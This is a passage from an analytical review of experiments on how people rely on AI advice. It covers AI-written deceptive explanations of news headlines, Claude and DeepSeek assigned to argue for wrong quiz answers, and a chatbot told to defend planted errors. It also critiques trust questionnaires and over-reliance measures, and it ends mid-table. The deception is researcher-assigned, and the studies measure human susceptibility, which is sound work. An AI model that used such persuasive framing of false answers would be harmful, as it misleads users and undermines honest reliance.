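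But people already leaned the right way, so honest explanations had less room to move them. Working back from the final ratings and the sizes of the changes gives starting ratings of about 3.3 for true headlines and 2.0 for false ones. This assumes that nearly all changes were towards the AI's label. The honest and deceptive conditions give almost the same starting ratings, as they should if the assumption holds. For someone who starts at 2.0 on a false headline, an honest explanation can lower the rating by at most 1 point, but a deceptive one can raise it by up to 3.

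A rough weight of advice is each change in rating divided by the distance from the first rating to the advised one, where the label "true" counts as advice to choose 5 and "false" as advice to choose 1.

| | Average change | Room to move | Share of the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| True headline, honest explanation | 0.54 | 1.77 | 31% |
| True headline, deceptive explanation | 0.94 | 2.30 | 41% |
| False headline, honest explanation | 0.39 | 1.00 | 39% |
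| False headline, deceptive explanation | 0.68 | 3.04 | 22% |

On this measure, deceptive explanations had more influence than honest ones on true headlines and less on false ones. The shares are approximate because they come from averages, not individual ratings. They still suggest that the greater effect of deceptive explanations came partly from people's initial ratings. The finding that explanations strengthened the effect of wrong labels doesn't have this problem, since it comes from comparing two groups who saw the same headlines and labels.

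This result may not hold for every kind of statement. When the researchers ran the same experiment with 610 people and trivia statements, wrong labels had a larger effect than they did on headlines, and explanations added no significant effect. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, has the labels for one trivia item the wrong way round. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

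### Logical validity

Danry and colleagues also sorted the explanations by logical validity. A valid explanation would, if true, guarantee that the label is right, but it may be false. According to one explanation, a headline about expansion plans at Newsmax, a conservative news channel, was true because the channel supported Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. This explanation is invalid because both claims could be true without Newsmax having any plans to expand.

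People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid (p = 0.02). The published coefficient is −0.35, but the fitted ratings differ by only about 0.23 (2.58 with valid explanations and 2.35 with invalid ones). For true headlines, validity made almost no difference. Danry and colleagues suggest that some people noticed when an explanation didn't support its label, and that teaching logic might therefore protect readers.

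This result is more a reason to run another experiment than a finding to act on. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so comparing valid with invalid explanations also means comparing different headlines. A better test would use both a valid and an invalid explanation for the same headline. It is also unclear whose ratings the analysis covers. According to the text, it covers only people who saw explanations, who gave about 6,000 ratings, but the results table lists 11,780, the number for all participants.

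### Paying people and models to persuade

An experiment can also measure persuasion without asking anyone for a first answer. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used a separate control group. (An earlier version of the paper listed Philipp Schoenegger first, and other researchers often cite it under his name.)

In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions with two options each, and earned money for right answers. The questions covered trivia, common illusions and forecasts of future events. A control group of 180 worked alone. The others chatted during the quiz with either a human who earned money for persuading them or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz-takers knew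 only that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

A follow-up used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, with its own control group and a partly different set of questions.

| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Steered towards right answers | Change | Steered towards wrong answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | +12.2 | 55.1% | −15.1 |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | +7.8 | 62.4% | −7.8 |
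| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | +8.3 | 57.8% | −17.5 |

When Claude argued for wrong answers, people chose them 44.9% of the time. People working alone chose them 29.8% of the time, so about two thirds of the errors people made with Claude would probably have happened without it.

Claude's misleading arguments seem to have lowered accuracy more than its help raised it, by 15.1 points compared with 12.2. But people working alone got 70.2% of answers right and 29.8% wrong, so there were more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Claude's help reduced wrong answers by 41%, while its misleading arguments reduced right answers by 22%. These percentages resemble Schemmer's measures, but are estimated from groups instead of individuals. They are also net figures, so they don't show whether some people moved away from what Claude recommended.

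Suppose a persuader is assigned an answer but says nothing. People in the control group would agree with it 70.2% of the time when the assigned answer was right and 29.8% when it was wrong, which gives a discrimination score (d′) of 1.06. With Claude, the rates were 82.4% and 44.9%, and d′ was again 1.06. So Claude made people more likely to accept whatever it argued for, without changing how well they told right answers from wrong ones. With DeepSeek, d′ fell from 1.37 to 1.18.

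The comparison between Claude and the humans is weaker evidence about the effect of explanations, because Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14. Liu and colleagues also found that Claude used more words of extreme certainty, such as "completely", and that this partly accounted for its advantage.

On the first question of the quiz, people followed Claude about 13 points more often than they followed human persuaders, but this lead shrank by about 1 point with each question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After people had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer despite Claude's arguments against it, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The average effect over ten questions therefore depends partly on the number of questions, and an experiment with one question might have found a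 larger effect.

### How the first question affects the result

People who have written down an answer may defend it. Yaniv (2012) suggests that people who already hold an opinion use other people's opinions differently from those who don't. People without an opinion of their own attend to all the opinions they receive and look for something near the middle.

Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that answering first may have anchored their participants and been one reason they rarely switched to correct advice. They cite earlier work in which having people decide alone first reduced over-reliance. In the headline experiment, the second slider started at the person's first rating, so keeping that rating took no effort.

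Chatbot users often ask a question because they have no answer yet. Experiments of this kind probably underestimate how persuasive an explanation is to such users.

A second question can also encourage people to change their answers. If researchers ask for a rating, show some feedback and then ask "Would you like to revise your estimate?", participants can guess what the study is about, and some may report a change of belief to be helpful. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* gives reasons to doubt that this explains most of the change in fact-checking studies. Corrections have similar effects when researchers measure belief indirectly, through the conclusions people draw, and an earlier study found that a wish to please the experimenter didn't account for differences between participants. The same may not hold for AI advice, but comparing people who see explanations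 with people who don't offers some protection, since both groups get the same invitation to revise.

### Regression to the mean

Ratings also change for no reason. Someone who rates a headline 1 today might rate it 2 tomorrow, because a single rating is partly chance. Extreme ratings tend to be followed by more moderate ones, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If ratings are equally spread out on both occasions, then:

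expected second rating = average + r × (first rating − average)

Here r is the correlation between people's ratings when nothing happens in between. With an average of 3 and r = 0.7, people who first gave a rating of 1 should give 3 + 0.7 × (1 − 3) = 1.6 the next time. That rise of 0.6 is more than twice the effect of the deceptive explanations on headlines, and it would happen without any explanation from an AI. The ends of the scale add to the problem, because someone at 1 can only stay there or go up.

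This distorts results when researchers select people by their first answer, such as skeptics or those who were least sure, but it doesn't distort an average over everybody, because the rises and falls cancel out. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* warns that single questions are often unreliable, and that their use has contributed to reports of corrections strengthening the false belief. Its experiment used several questions for each belief.

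Schemmer's two measures also select people by their first answer. On a yes-or-no question, someone who guesses both times will switch half the time, and so would score 50% on both measures without reading the advice.

Chance differences at the start can affect whole groups too. In the hotel review experiment, accuracy rose by 2.5 points after advice with highlighted words and fell by 1.6 points after advice without them (p = 0.02). This difference may not show that the highlights helped. Merely following more of the advice would not have raised accuracy, because half of it was wrong, but the group with highlights had started 1.7 points lower, before anyone saw any advice. Final accuracy was 56.3% with highlights and 53.9% without, which was not a significant difference.

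### Using a separate control group

Researchers can instead leave out the first question and compare people who saw the explanation with a separate group who didn't. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* also describes this option for research on misinformation. In this design, nobody has committed to an earlier answer, and regression to the mean affects neither group.

Comparing separate groups is less precise than asking the same people before and after. People differ a great deal in what they believe to begin with, and subtracting each person's first rating removes most of that variation. If the correlation between first and second ratings (r) is 0.7, an experiment with separate groups needs about 3.3 times as many people in each group to match the precision of one group that answers twice, or almost seven times as many in total. Researchers also can't tell who changed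 their mind when each person answers only once, so they can't calculate Schemmer's measures for individuals.

Researchers can combine before-and-after questions with a comparison group. One group answers, sees the explanation and answers again. The other also answers twice, but in between sees either the AI answer without an explanation or nothing. Subtracting the second group's change from the first group's removes the effects of regression to the mean and of being asked twice. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* used this design to test fact-checks, with a comparison group that received no correction.

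Committing to a first answer can still affect the results, because everyone has given one. To measure that effect, researchers can ask only half of each group for a first answer and see whether the explanation affects that half's final answers less. Psychologists call this a Solomon four-group design. It requires more participants, but it would show directly how much the usual method underestimates persuasion.

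These designs usually take the last measurement within seconds of the explanation. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, people who had read corrections believed false headlines less. After a delay, their beliefs drifted back towards the starting level, though they still believed the headlines less than people who had seen no correction. An immediate second rating can't show whether a belief that comes from an AI's wrong explanation fades in the same way.

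### General trust is not a baseline for an answer

Some researchers ask one question about trust in AI at the start of a study and repeat it at the end. Comparing the responses shows whether people's general attitude changed, but not whether an explanation changed anyone's mind about a particular answer. For example, a person might accept three wrong answers because of the explanations given for them, spot the error in a fourth, and leave the study trusting AI less than before.

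In the hotel review experiment, people who saw highlighted words switched to correct advice more often than the other group, but their trust in the AI was about the same, averaging 4.40 out of 7 compared with 4.45. *Annie, Are You Okay?* therefore measures people's opinion of the AI, their awareness of its influence and the change in their decisions as separate outcomes. It cites a study in which radiologists thought less of identical advice when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the label did not affect how much they relied on it.

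General trust is somewhat related to behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a questionnaire about reliance on the AI correlated at 0.43 with how often people followed its advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people.

The headline experiment suggests that this connection may not extend to explanations. Danry and colleagues asked people afterwards how much they trusted the AI, and those who trusted it more were more likely to go along with wrong labels. But trust was not significantly related to how much further a deceptive explanation moved them, for either true or false headlines.

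## Do trust questionnaires predict what people do?

Researchers often use questionnaires, even though Danry and colleagues found that general trust was little help in predicting the extra effect of deceptive explanations. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected ratings such as trust, confidence or usefulness as well as measuring behaviour. Questionnaires are cheap to run, and they let researchers ask directly about an attitude they could otherwise only infer from behaviour. It is less clear whether the answers can predict who will accept a wrong answer from an AI.

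### From one question to twelve

The simplest trust questionnaire is a single question, such as "How much do you trust the AI, from 0 to 10?" It takes a few seconds, so researchers can ask it after each of the AI's answers. But any one rating is partly random, and "trust" may mean competence to one person and honesty to another.

Averaging the answers to several questions reduces chance variation. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) used a six-item survey in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Many researchers write their own questions and use them in only one study, which makes results hard to compare.

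Research on trust in AI most often uses a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems. People rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven of the statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust. Jian and colleagues found that trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, with correlations of about −0.95, and concluded that they were two ends of one scale. Many researchers therefore reverse the five distrust ratings, so that 7 becomes 1, and average all twelve.

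### Trust and distrust

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested this questionnaire on 1,485 people in the United States, replacing "system" with "AI". Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, with the AI working well in one and failing in the other. The failing chatbot said, for example, that the sky is brown, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

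Average trust in the chatbot was 4.57 when its answers were right and 2.00 when they were wrong, so the questionnaire can detect a large difference in answer quality. But the wrong answers were easy to spot, such as the claim that the sky is brown, so the result doesn't show whether trust scores also fall when a wrong answer comes with a good argument.

The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis to test whether one underlying attitude or two better accounted for the correlations between people's answers.

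| Measure of fit | One factor | Two factors | Usual standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.157 | 0.103 | below 0.06 |
| SRMR (lower is better) | 0.085 | 0.051 | 0.08 or below |
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.887 | 0.952 | 0.95 or above |

The model with separate factors for trust and distrust fits clearly better, although it still misses one of the three standards.

Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, much weaker than −0.95. Much of this correlation comes from the study design, because a failing AI lowers trust and raises distrust at the same time. Removing the differences between the four videos, using the published averages and standard deviations, leaves a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video.

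An overall score hides this distinction. Someone who answers 6 to all twelve statements reports high trust and high distrust, and scores 4.3 overall once the distrust answers are reversed. Someone who answers 2 to all twelve reports little of either and scores 3.7. The first could be someone who is happy to let a chatbot write poems but always double-checks its references, and the second could be someone who has never used one. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting separate averages for trust and distrust.

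The two factors may partly result from the questionnaire's wording. People sometimes misread negative statements, which can make those statements group together even if they measure the same attitude as the positive ones. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that trust and distrust also relate differently to people's feelings. Trust correlated at 0.41 with positive feelings and −0.32 with negative ones. Distrust correlated at 0.46 with negative feelings but only −0.17 with positive ones.

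But the same pattern could appear if some people give high ratings to everything. This would move all four correlations upwards, making the positive ones stronger and the negative ones weaker.

Nobody in this study had to act on an AI's advice, so the study can't show whether either score predicts reliance. It does show that the questionnaire measures something consistently, though probably not a single attitude.

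### What a rating of 5 means

The points on a Likert scale are in order, but nobody knows how far apart they are. Suppose ten people read plain explanations and all rate their trust 5 out of 7. Another ten read persuasive explanations, and six of them choose 7 while four choose 3. The averages are 5.0 and 5.4, so the persuasive explanations seem to have produced more trust. But if going from 5 to 7 reflects only as much extra trust as one ordinary step, 7 should count as 6. The second average then drops to 4.8, below the first group's 5.0.

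Researchers can check for this by comparing, at each step of the scale, the share of each group that gave that rating or a higher one. If the same group is ahead or level at every step, its average can't be lower, however the steps are spaced. In the example, six people in the persuasive group and none in the plain group chose 6 or more. But all ten people in the plain group chose 4 or more, compared with six in the persuasive group, so researchers can't tell from these ratings which group trusted the answers more.

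Another option is ordinal regression, which estimates the spacing between answer choices from the data instead of assuming equal steps. It does have to assume a distribution for the underlying attitude, often a bell curve.

People also use the same scale differently. One person gives 7 to anything that works, while another never goes above 5. Random assignment spreads these habits across the groups, so they add noise to a comparison of averages but don't bias it. They distort correlations more, because people who choose high numbers everywhere make two unrelated questionnaires seem related and make the link between a questionnaire and behaviour look weaker than it is.

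Chance variation weakens that link too. The usual formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of behaviour measure)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that isn't due to chance. Suppose the true correlation between trust and reliance is 0.6. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and the behaviour measure, based on only a few decisions, has a reliability of 0.4, researchers will see a correlation of 0.36. So a weak correlation doesn't prove that trust has little to do with reliance.

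### More trust, same score

Ratings of trust may also reflect how pleasant a text is to read. Fernandes and colleagues asked 559 people to solve ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with an AI chat window. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI alone got five of the ten right. Some people saw only the AI's answer, some also saw a summary of its reasoning, and some saw the full reasoning trace before they could reveal the answer.

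| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Problems solved out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Enjoyment (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

"Enjoyment" here is what the researchers call hedonic quality, meaning how interesting and exciting people found the system.

Summaries raised trust (p = 0.011) but not performance. The 95% interval for their effect on the score, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 0.4 fewer problems solved to about 0.2 more, so a large benefit is unlikely. Full traces also raised trust (p = 0.030), but people who saw them solved 0.72 fewer problems than people who saw only the answer (p < 0.001).

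The cause of that drop is uncertain because the full traces came from the smaller gpt-oss-20b instead of GPT-5. The two models solved these problems equally well on their own, but they may have differed in how clearly they wrote and how well they answered follow-up questions. The button that revealed the answer was another difference.

The summaries show that an explanation can raise trust without helping the user. People may still have relied on the AI more, because accepting more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones can leave their scores unchanged.

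Fernandes and colleagues tested whether trust or enjoyment better predicted how far people overestimated their own scores. The two correlated at 0.65. With both in the same model, enjoyment was a significant predictor (coefficient 0.15, p = 0.007) and trust wasn't (0.09, p = 0.13). The researchers suggest that fluent, engaging text makes people feel they have done well.

It is plausible that enjoyment matters more than trust, but the data can't show this because the two coefficients are close together and the ratings overlap so much. People also gave all of these ratings after finishing the problems, so those who thought they had done well may have liked and trusted the AI more for that reason.

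Another questionnaire in the experiment asked people how carefully they plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking when they work with AI. People who rated themselves highly overestimated their performance slightly more than others did (r = 0.18) and were more confident in their answers (r = 0.33). Some of this could again be a habit of choosing high numbers, but the scores didn't identify people who were good at monitoring themselves.

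### A correlation that changes sign

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) measured trust and reliance in the same people. They showed 208 participants eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, a second saw an explanation of the AI's certainty, and a third saw no explanation. Everyone could open the two documents on which the AI had based each verdict. At the end, participants rated ten statements about the AI from 1 to 5, giving each person a trust score between 10 and 50.

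People who trusted the AI more used its predictions more often, with a correlation of 0.425, almost the same as the 0.43 in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. But Warren and colleagues report negative correlations within all three groups.

| | Average trust | Used the AI's prediction | Reported correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of certainty | 33.4 | 51.8% | −0.35 |
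| Explanation of verdict | 33.9 | 57.8% | −0.17 |
| No explanation | 32.0 | 54.2% | −0.35 |

Pooling groups can reverse a correlation. Imagine two groups, one using a good AI and the other a poor one. Within each group, the more trusting people follow the AI slightly less often. But everyone with the good AI trusts it more and follows it more than anyone with the poor one. Put all of these people on one chart and the overall trend slopes upwards. This is known as Simpson's paradox. For groups of equal size, the arithmetic is:

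pooled covariance = average covariance within groups + covariance of the group averages

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and has the same sign as their correlation. When the first term is negative, the pooled result can be positive only if the second term is large, which requires the groups to differ a lot in both trust and reliance.

The group averages hardly differ. Average trust varies by less than 2 points between groups, compared with a standard deviation of about 8.6 points among individuals. Use of the AI's predictions varies by 6 percentage points between groups, compared with a standard deviation of about 19 points among individuals. Both standard deviations are estimates from the published averages and p-values. Group differences this small add less than 0.01 to the pooled correlation.

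Three negative correlations in groups this similar can't combine into a pooled correlation of 0.425, so some of the published figures must be wrong. Sign errors alone wouldn't explain the discrepancy, because correlations of 0.35, 0.17 and 0.35 would pool to about 0.36 at most.

The negative figures may belong to a different comparison. Their average is −0.29, the same as the correlation Warren and colleagues report between trust and how often people said they had used the evidence. Someone would need to reanalyze the raw data to confirm this. For now, the overall figure of 0.425 seems safer because it fits the regression published with it.

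Even so, 0.425 covers correct and wrong predictions together. It suggests that trusting people accept more of what the AI produces, but not that they are worse at spotting its errors. It is also unclear whether trust led people to use the AI's predictions, because participants rated their trust at the end. Using the predictions may have led them to trust the AI, or finding that it matched the evidence may have led them both to use its predictions and to trust it. Some of the questionnaire's statements are also close to questions about behaviour, such as whether people would feel comfortable acting on the AI's information. This overlap makes a questionnaire seem to predict behaviour better than a pure measure of attitude would.

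The trust scores also did not reveal that explanations made people check much less. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who were given one. Average trust was just 1 to 2 points higher in the groups with explanations, a difference that could easily be chance.

This reduced checking didn't clearly lead to more errors. People used wrong predictions 32.1% of the time with explanations of certainty, 39.5% with explanations of the verdict and 35.5% with neither. They rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than no explanation. As with the one-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested, these ratings didn't indicate whether an explanation helped people reject wrong answers.

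### Trust just before a decision

Trust ratings seem to predict behaviour better when people give them close to the decision. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), each person worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each rating with what the person did on the next problem.

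Sixty people answered school science questions, half of them with a well-calibrated AI and half with an overconfident one. Twenty doctors worked with a well-calibrated AI to diagnose made-up patients from lists of symptoms. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control how often it was right (71% for the calibrated version and 64% for the overconfident one). It gave no explanations in this first experiment.

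The analysis covers cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The ranges below are for the three set-ups.

| What the person did | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 0.796 to 0.949 |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | 0.500 to 0.780 |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was correct | −0.903 to −0.742 |

The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

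These correlations aren't comparable with the much lower 0.425 from the fact-checking study, because Srinivasan and Thomason grouped all decisions by trust rating and correlated the ratings with the average behaviour in each group. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual decisions. Suppose the chance of switching rises steadily from 20% at a trust rating of 0 to 60% at a rating of 10, and that every rating is equally common. The correlation would be 1.0 across the eleven averages but 0.26 across individual decisions, because at any level of trust people sometimes switch and sometimes don't.

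The reported p-values, all below 0.001, make the evidence look stronger than it is. A correlation of 0.5 across eleven points would have a p-value of about 0.12, so the test must have counted individual decisions. It treated those decisions as independent, although many came from the same people.

The analysis also combines two effects. People who generally trust the AI more may follow it more often, and any one person may follow it more when their trust is higher than usual. Only the second effect would show that ratings track changes in a person's readiness to accept advice. Separating the two effects would require comparing each person's ratings with their own average.

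Still, the pattern was the same in all three set-ups and for both doctors and laypeople. This is reasonable evidence that trust predicts acceptance when the rating is recent and people have just learned whether the AI was right. Asking for the rating didn't seem to change behaviour much. People switched to wrong advice 34.8% of the time when they were asked about trust and 37.2% of the time when they weren't.

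People who reported higher trust were more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. The trust ratings therefore tracked acceptance bias, but they don't show that trusting people were better or worse at telling right advice from wrong.

The researchers also tested whether an AI could use the ratings. In one experiment, 60 people answered science questions with help from Llama 3.1, a small language model from Meta. For half of them, the model added an argument for its answer when their trust was below 5 and an argument for the other answer when it was above 8.

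| | No adjustment | Adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The adjustment appears to have helped, but the explanations may have changed people's trust, and so changed which later decisions counted as "low trust" or "high trust". The two columns may therefore compare somewhat different people and problems. Results for all decisions combined avoid this weakness. In earlier experiments with the simulated AI, adjusting in both directions gave the highest overall accuracy of the conditions tested, for both the science questions and the diagnoses.

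Srinivasan and Thomason then tried to estimate trust from the record of each session, without asking people, using five methods based on factors such as how often the AI had recently been right. On new sessions, the estimates correlated with reported trust at only 0.25 to 0.51 and were poor at finding moments of very low or high trust. This is a good argument for asking people, because their ratings contained information the researchers couldn't recover from the record.

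### Attitudes and appropriate reliance

In their 2022 position paper, Scharowski and colleagues argue that researchers should measure trust by asking people about it, because trust is an attitude and can't be observed directly. On this view, trust is only one of the things that affect what people do, so a weak link between questionnaire answers and behaviour isn't a fault in the questionnaire.

Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Measuring only trust or only reliance would have been misleading, so Scharowski and colleagues suggest measuring both.

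A more basic objection is that "trust" may be the wrong word for machines. Some philosophers hold that trusting someone means accepting that they could betray you, and an object can't betray anyone. On this view, people can only rely on an AI, and a trust questionnaire tries to measure something that doesn't exist. Scharowski and colleagues mention a compromise of using the word only when people attribute intentions to the AI. Many people may well do so with a chatbot that writes in the first person. Even if the objection is right, the ratings aren't meaningless, because people give different ratings to AI systems that work and systems that fail.

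Raees and Papangelis also point out that a trust score can't show whether someone's reliance is appropriate. A person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, whether or not they are both right. Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, which has to be checked case by case.

Researchers disagree about which cases to count. Raees and Papangelis describe three views:

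- The traditional view, used in ten of the 22 experiments, looks only at the AI's answer and the person's final decision. Ending up with a wrong AI answer is over-reliance, whatever the person thought at first.
- The appropriateness view is the one behind Schemmer's two measures, which leave out cases of initial agreement.
- The dominance view is the one behind Cabitza's eight-way scheme, which asks whether the AI's influence was beneficial or detrimental.

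The same events can get quite different labels:

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Correct | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
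| Right | Correct | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The third row is confusing because, under the dominance view, a person can "over-rely" on correct advice and benefit from it. Anyone comparing over-reliance rates between studies has to check which definition each study used.

Someone who rates their trust at 6 out of 7 could appear in any row of this table. That supports Raees and Papangelis's criticism, but it doesn't refute Scharowski and colleagues, who never claimed that trust scores measure appropriate reliance.

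### When to ask for a rating

Trust ratings are the right measure when researchers want to study the attitude itself, such as whether people feel comfortable with a system or whether a new style of explanation changes how they see it. Ratings can also help explain behaviour. If two people accept the same wrong answer, one because the explanation convinced them and the other because they were in a hurry, their trust ratings will probably differ. A better explanation would help only the first person.

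Ratings also help detect a mismatch between how people feel and how well they do. Fernandes and colleagues needed both trust ratings and scores to find that summaries made people more trusting without helping them solve problems. For a system that adapts to a user's trust from one answer to the next, asking the user a quick question seems to work better than guessing from the record of the interaction.

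To find out how many wrong answers people accept, researchers have to record people's decisions. A trust score from the end of a session also can't show how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, because it covers both kinds of answer.

Ratings of individual answers, like those that Fan, Zhang and Yuan collected, can also show how well a person's trust separates correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose someone rates their trust in four correct answers at 6, 5, 5 and 4, and in four wrong ones at 5, 4, 3 and 3. These ratings give an AUC of 0.84. AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so the steps on the scale don't have to be equal, and someone who rated every answer one point higher would get the same result.

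## Over-reliance in open conversation: planted errors and activity logs

Trust ratings, probabilities and accept-or-reject judgments work best when each AI answer is clearly right or wrong, which is less often the case in ordinary chatbot use. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 real conversations and found factual claims in only 12 of the responses, nine of which contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a figure that was slightly off or an invented book title credited to a real author. A user might keep most of such a response and drop one sentence, which is neither accepting nor rejecting it.

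*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance as relying on a language model beyond its warranted capabilities. Most experiments study people accepting wrong output, but the definition also covers handing over decisions inappropriately. Someone who lets a chatbot choose their career might be over-relying on it even if everything it wrote was true.

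### Why the usual measures strain

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the older measures fail for three reasons. Conversations have no single moment of decision, since an early suggestion can shape every question that follows. The answers are long, and people may rely on a whole plan, one paragraph or a single number. People also use chatbots for things like relationship advice, where researchers have no answer key.

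The paper proposes these measures, among others:

| Difficulty | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Many rounds of conversation | How much each turn influences the user, and how much AI material they adopt over the session |
| Long, partly correct answers | Which parts people keep, and how similar their final text is to the AI's |
| No agreed right answer | Whether people reach their goals, measured days or weeks later if necessary |
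| Fluent, persuasive text | How often people rely on planted errors, and whether they check |

Some of these would need care. Edit distance, for example, measures similarity by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Suppose a chatbot writes a 200-word summary with one wrong word. One person pastes it and corrects that word, and another rewrites every sentence but keeps the mistake. Edit distance makes the first person look far more reliant, although only the second accepted the mistake.

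Judging reliance by outcomes has a different problem, which is that outcomes don't depend only on the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest calling it over-reliance when someone relies on the model and doesn't get the outcome they wanted. By that definition, a traveller who follows correct advice but misses a flight because the train breaks down has over-relied, while someone who follows wrong medical advice but happens to recover has not. Asking whether the person would have done better without the AI would help, but it requires a comparison group.

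### Planting errors in a chatbot's replies

Planted errors avoid some of these difficulties because researchers know what is false and can look for it in people's finished work. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 77 people from two universities to do three tasks with a chatbot based on GPT-4. Participants had 15 minutes for each task, except the ranking task, which had two 15-minute rounds.

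| Task | What the researchers planted | Over-reliance score |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the Moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking | How much worse people ranked with the chatbot than without it, rescaled from 0 to 1 |
| Summarize a 700-word article about sneezing | 11 altered facts | Share of the 11 that appeared in the summary |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 wrong details, such as false admission prices | Share of the 20 that appeared in the plan |

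The researchers told the chatbot to defend its errors. It justified a high rank for matches on the Moon, for example, by pointing to the limited oxygen there. People could check the ranking with common sense, the summary against the article and the travel details with a search engine.

People ranked the items less accurately with the chatbot than without it in both the Moon and desert tasks (p < 0.05). The other two tasks had no baseline without the chatbot, but they need one less. For example, one altered fact was that sneezing flushes out cells instead of particulates. Few people would write that on their own, so if it appears in a summary, it almost certainly came from the chatbot.

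The ranking score is harder to interpret because the least harmed participant gets 0 and the most harmed gets 1. Suppose the change in average error ranged from 1 place better to 5 places worse. Someone who ranked equally well with and without the chatbot would then score (0 + 1)/6, or 0.17, rather than 0.

The scores for the summary and the trip don't show whether people noticed the errors. Someone can avoid a false statement by leaving out the whole topic, or by never asking the question that would have produced it. The scores also ignore the correct material that people kept. In an invented example, a chatbot's draft contains 29 correct claims and 11 wrong ones:

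| | Correct claims kept | Wrong claims kept | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies nearly everything | 26 (90%) | 10 (91%) | −1 point |
| Checks against the article | 26 (90%) | 3 (27%) | 62 points |
| Uses little of the draft | 8 (28%) | 3 (27%) | 0 points |

The last two people have the same over-reliance score, but only one of them could tell right claims from wrong ones. Counting both right and wrong claims would give a separate acceptance rate for each in long answers, ideally using only claims the person had seen.

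The study also had no version of the chatbot that stated the same errors without justifying them, so it can't show how much false material people adopted because of the chatbot's arguments.

### What the activity logs contained

Liu, Zhou and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people who over-rely behave differently while they work. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, deleting and pauses of more than three seconds. Removing incomplete logs left 62 for the ranking task, 70 for the summary and 60 for the trip.

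The researchers cut each log into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and gave every window the person's score for the whole task. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and rebuild it, turned each window into a short list of numbers. A program grouped similar windows into 154 clusters. The researchers kept 54 of these, and in 18 the over-reliance scores were significantly higher or lower than in the rest of the data.

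By examining typical windows and reading people's own accounts of how they had worked, the researchers identified five patterns:

| Behaviour | Task | High over-reliance | Low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
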